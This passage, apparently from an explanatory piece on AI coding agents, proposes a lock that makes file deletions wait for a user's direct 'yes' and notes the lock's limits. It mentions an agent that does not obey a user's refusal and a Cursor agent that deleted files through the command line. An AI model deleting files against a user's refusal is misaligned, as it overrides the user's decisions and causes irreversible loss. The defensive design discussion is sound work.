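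None of these five remedies would make agent B obey a refusal, but a lock on deletions would come closer. The software that carries out deletions could be set not to run until it receives a "yes" directly from the user, so that the answer matters whatever the agent is inclined to do. The lock has to cover every route to the files, including the command line that the Cursor agent used, and it will slow down every legitimate deletion. It also won't help if the user approves requests without thinking.
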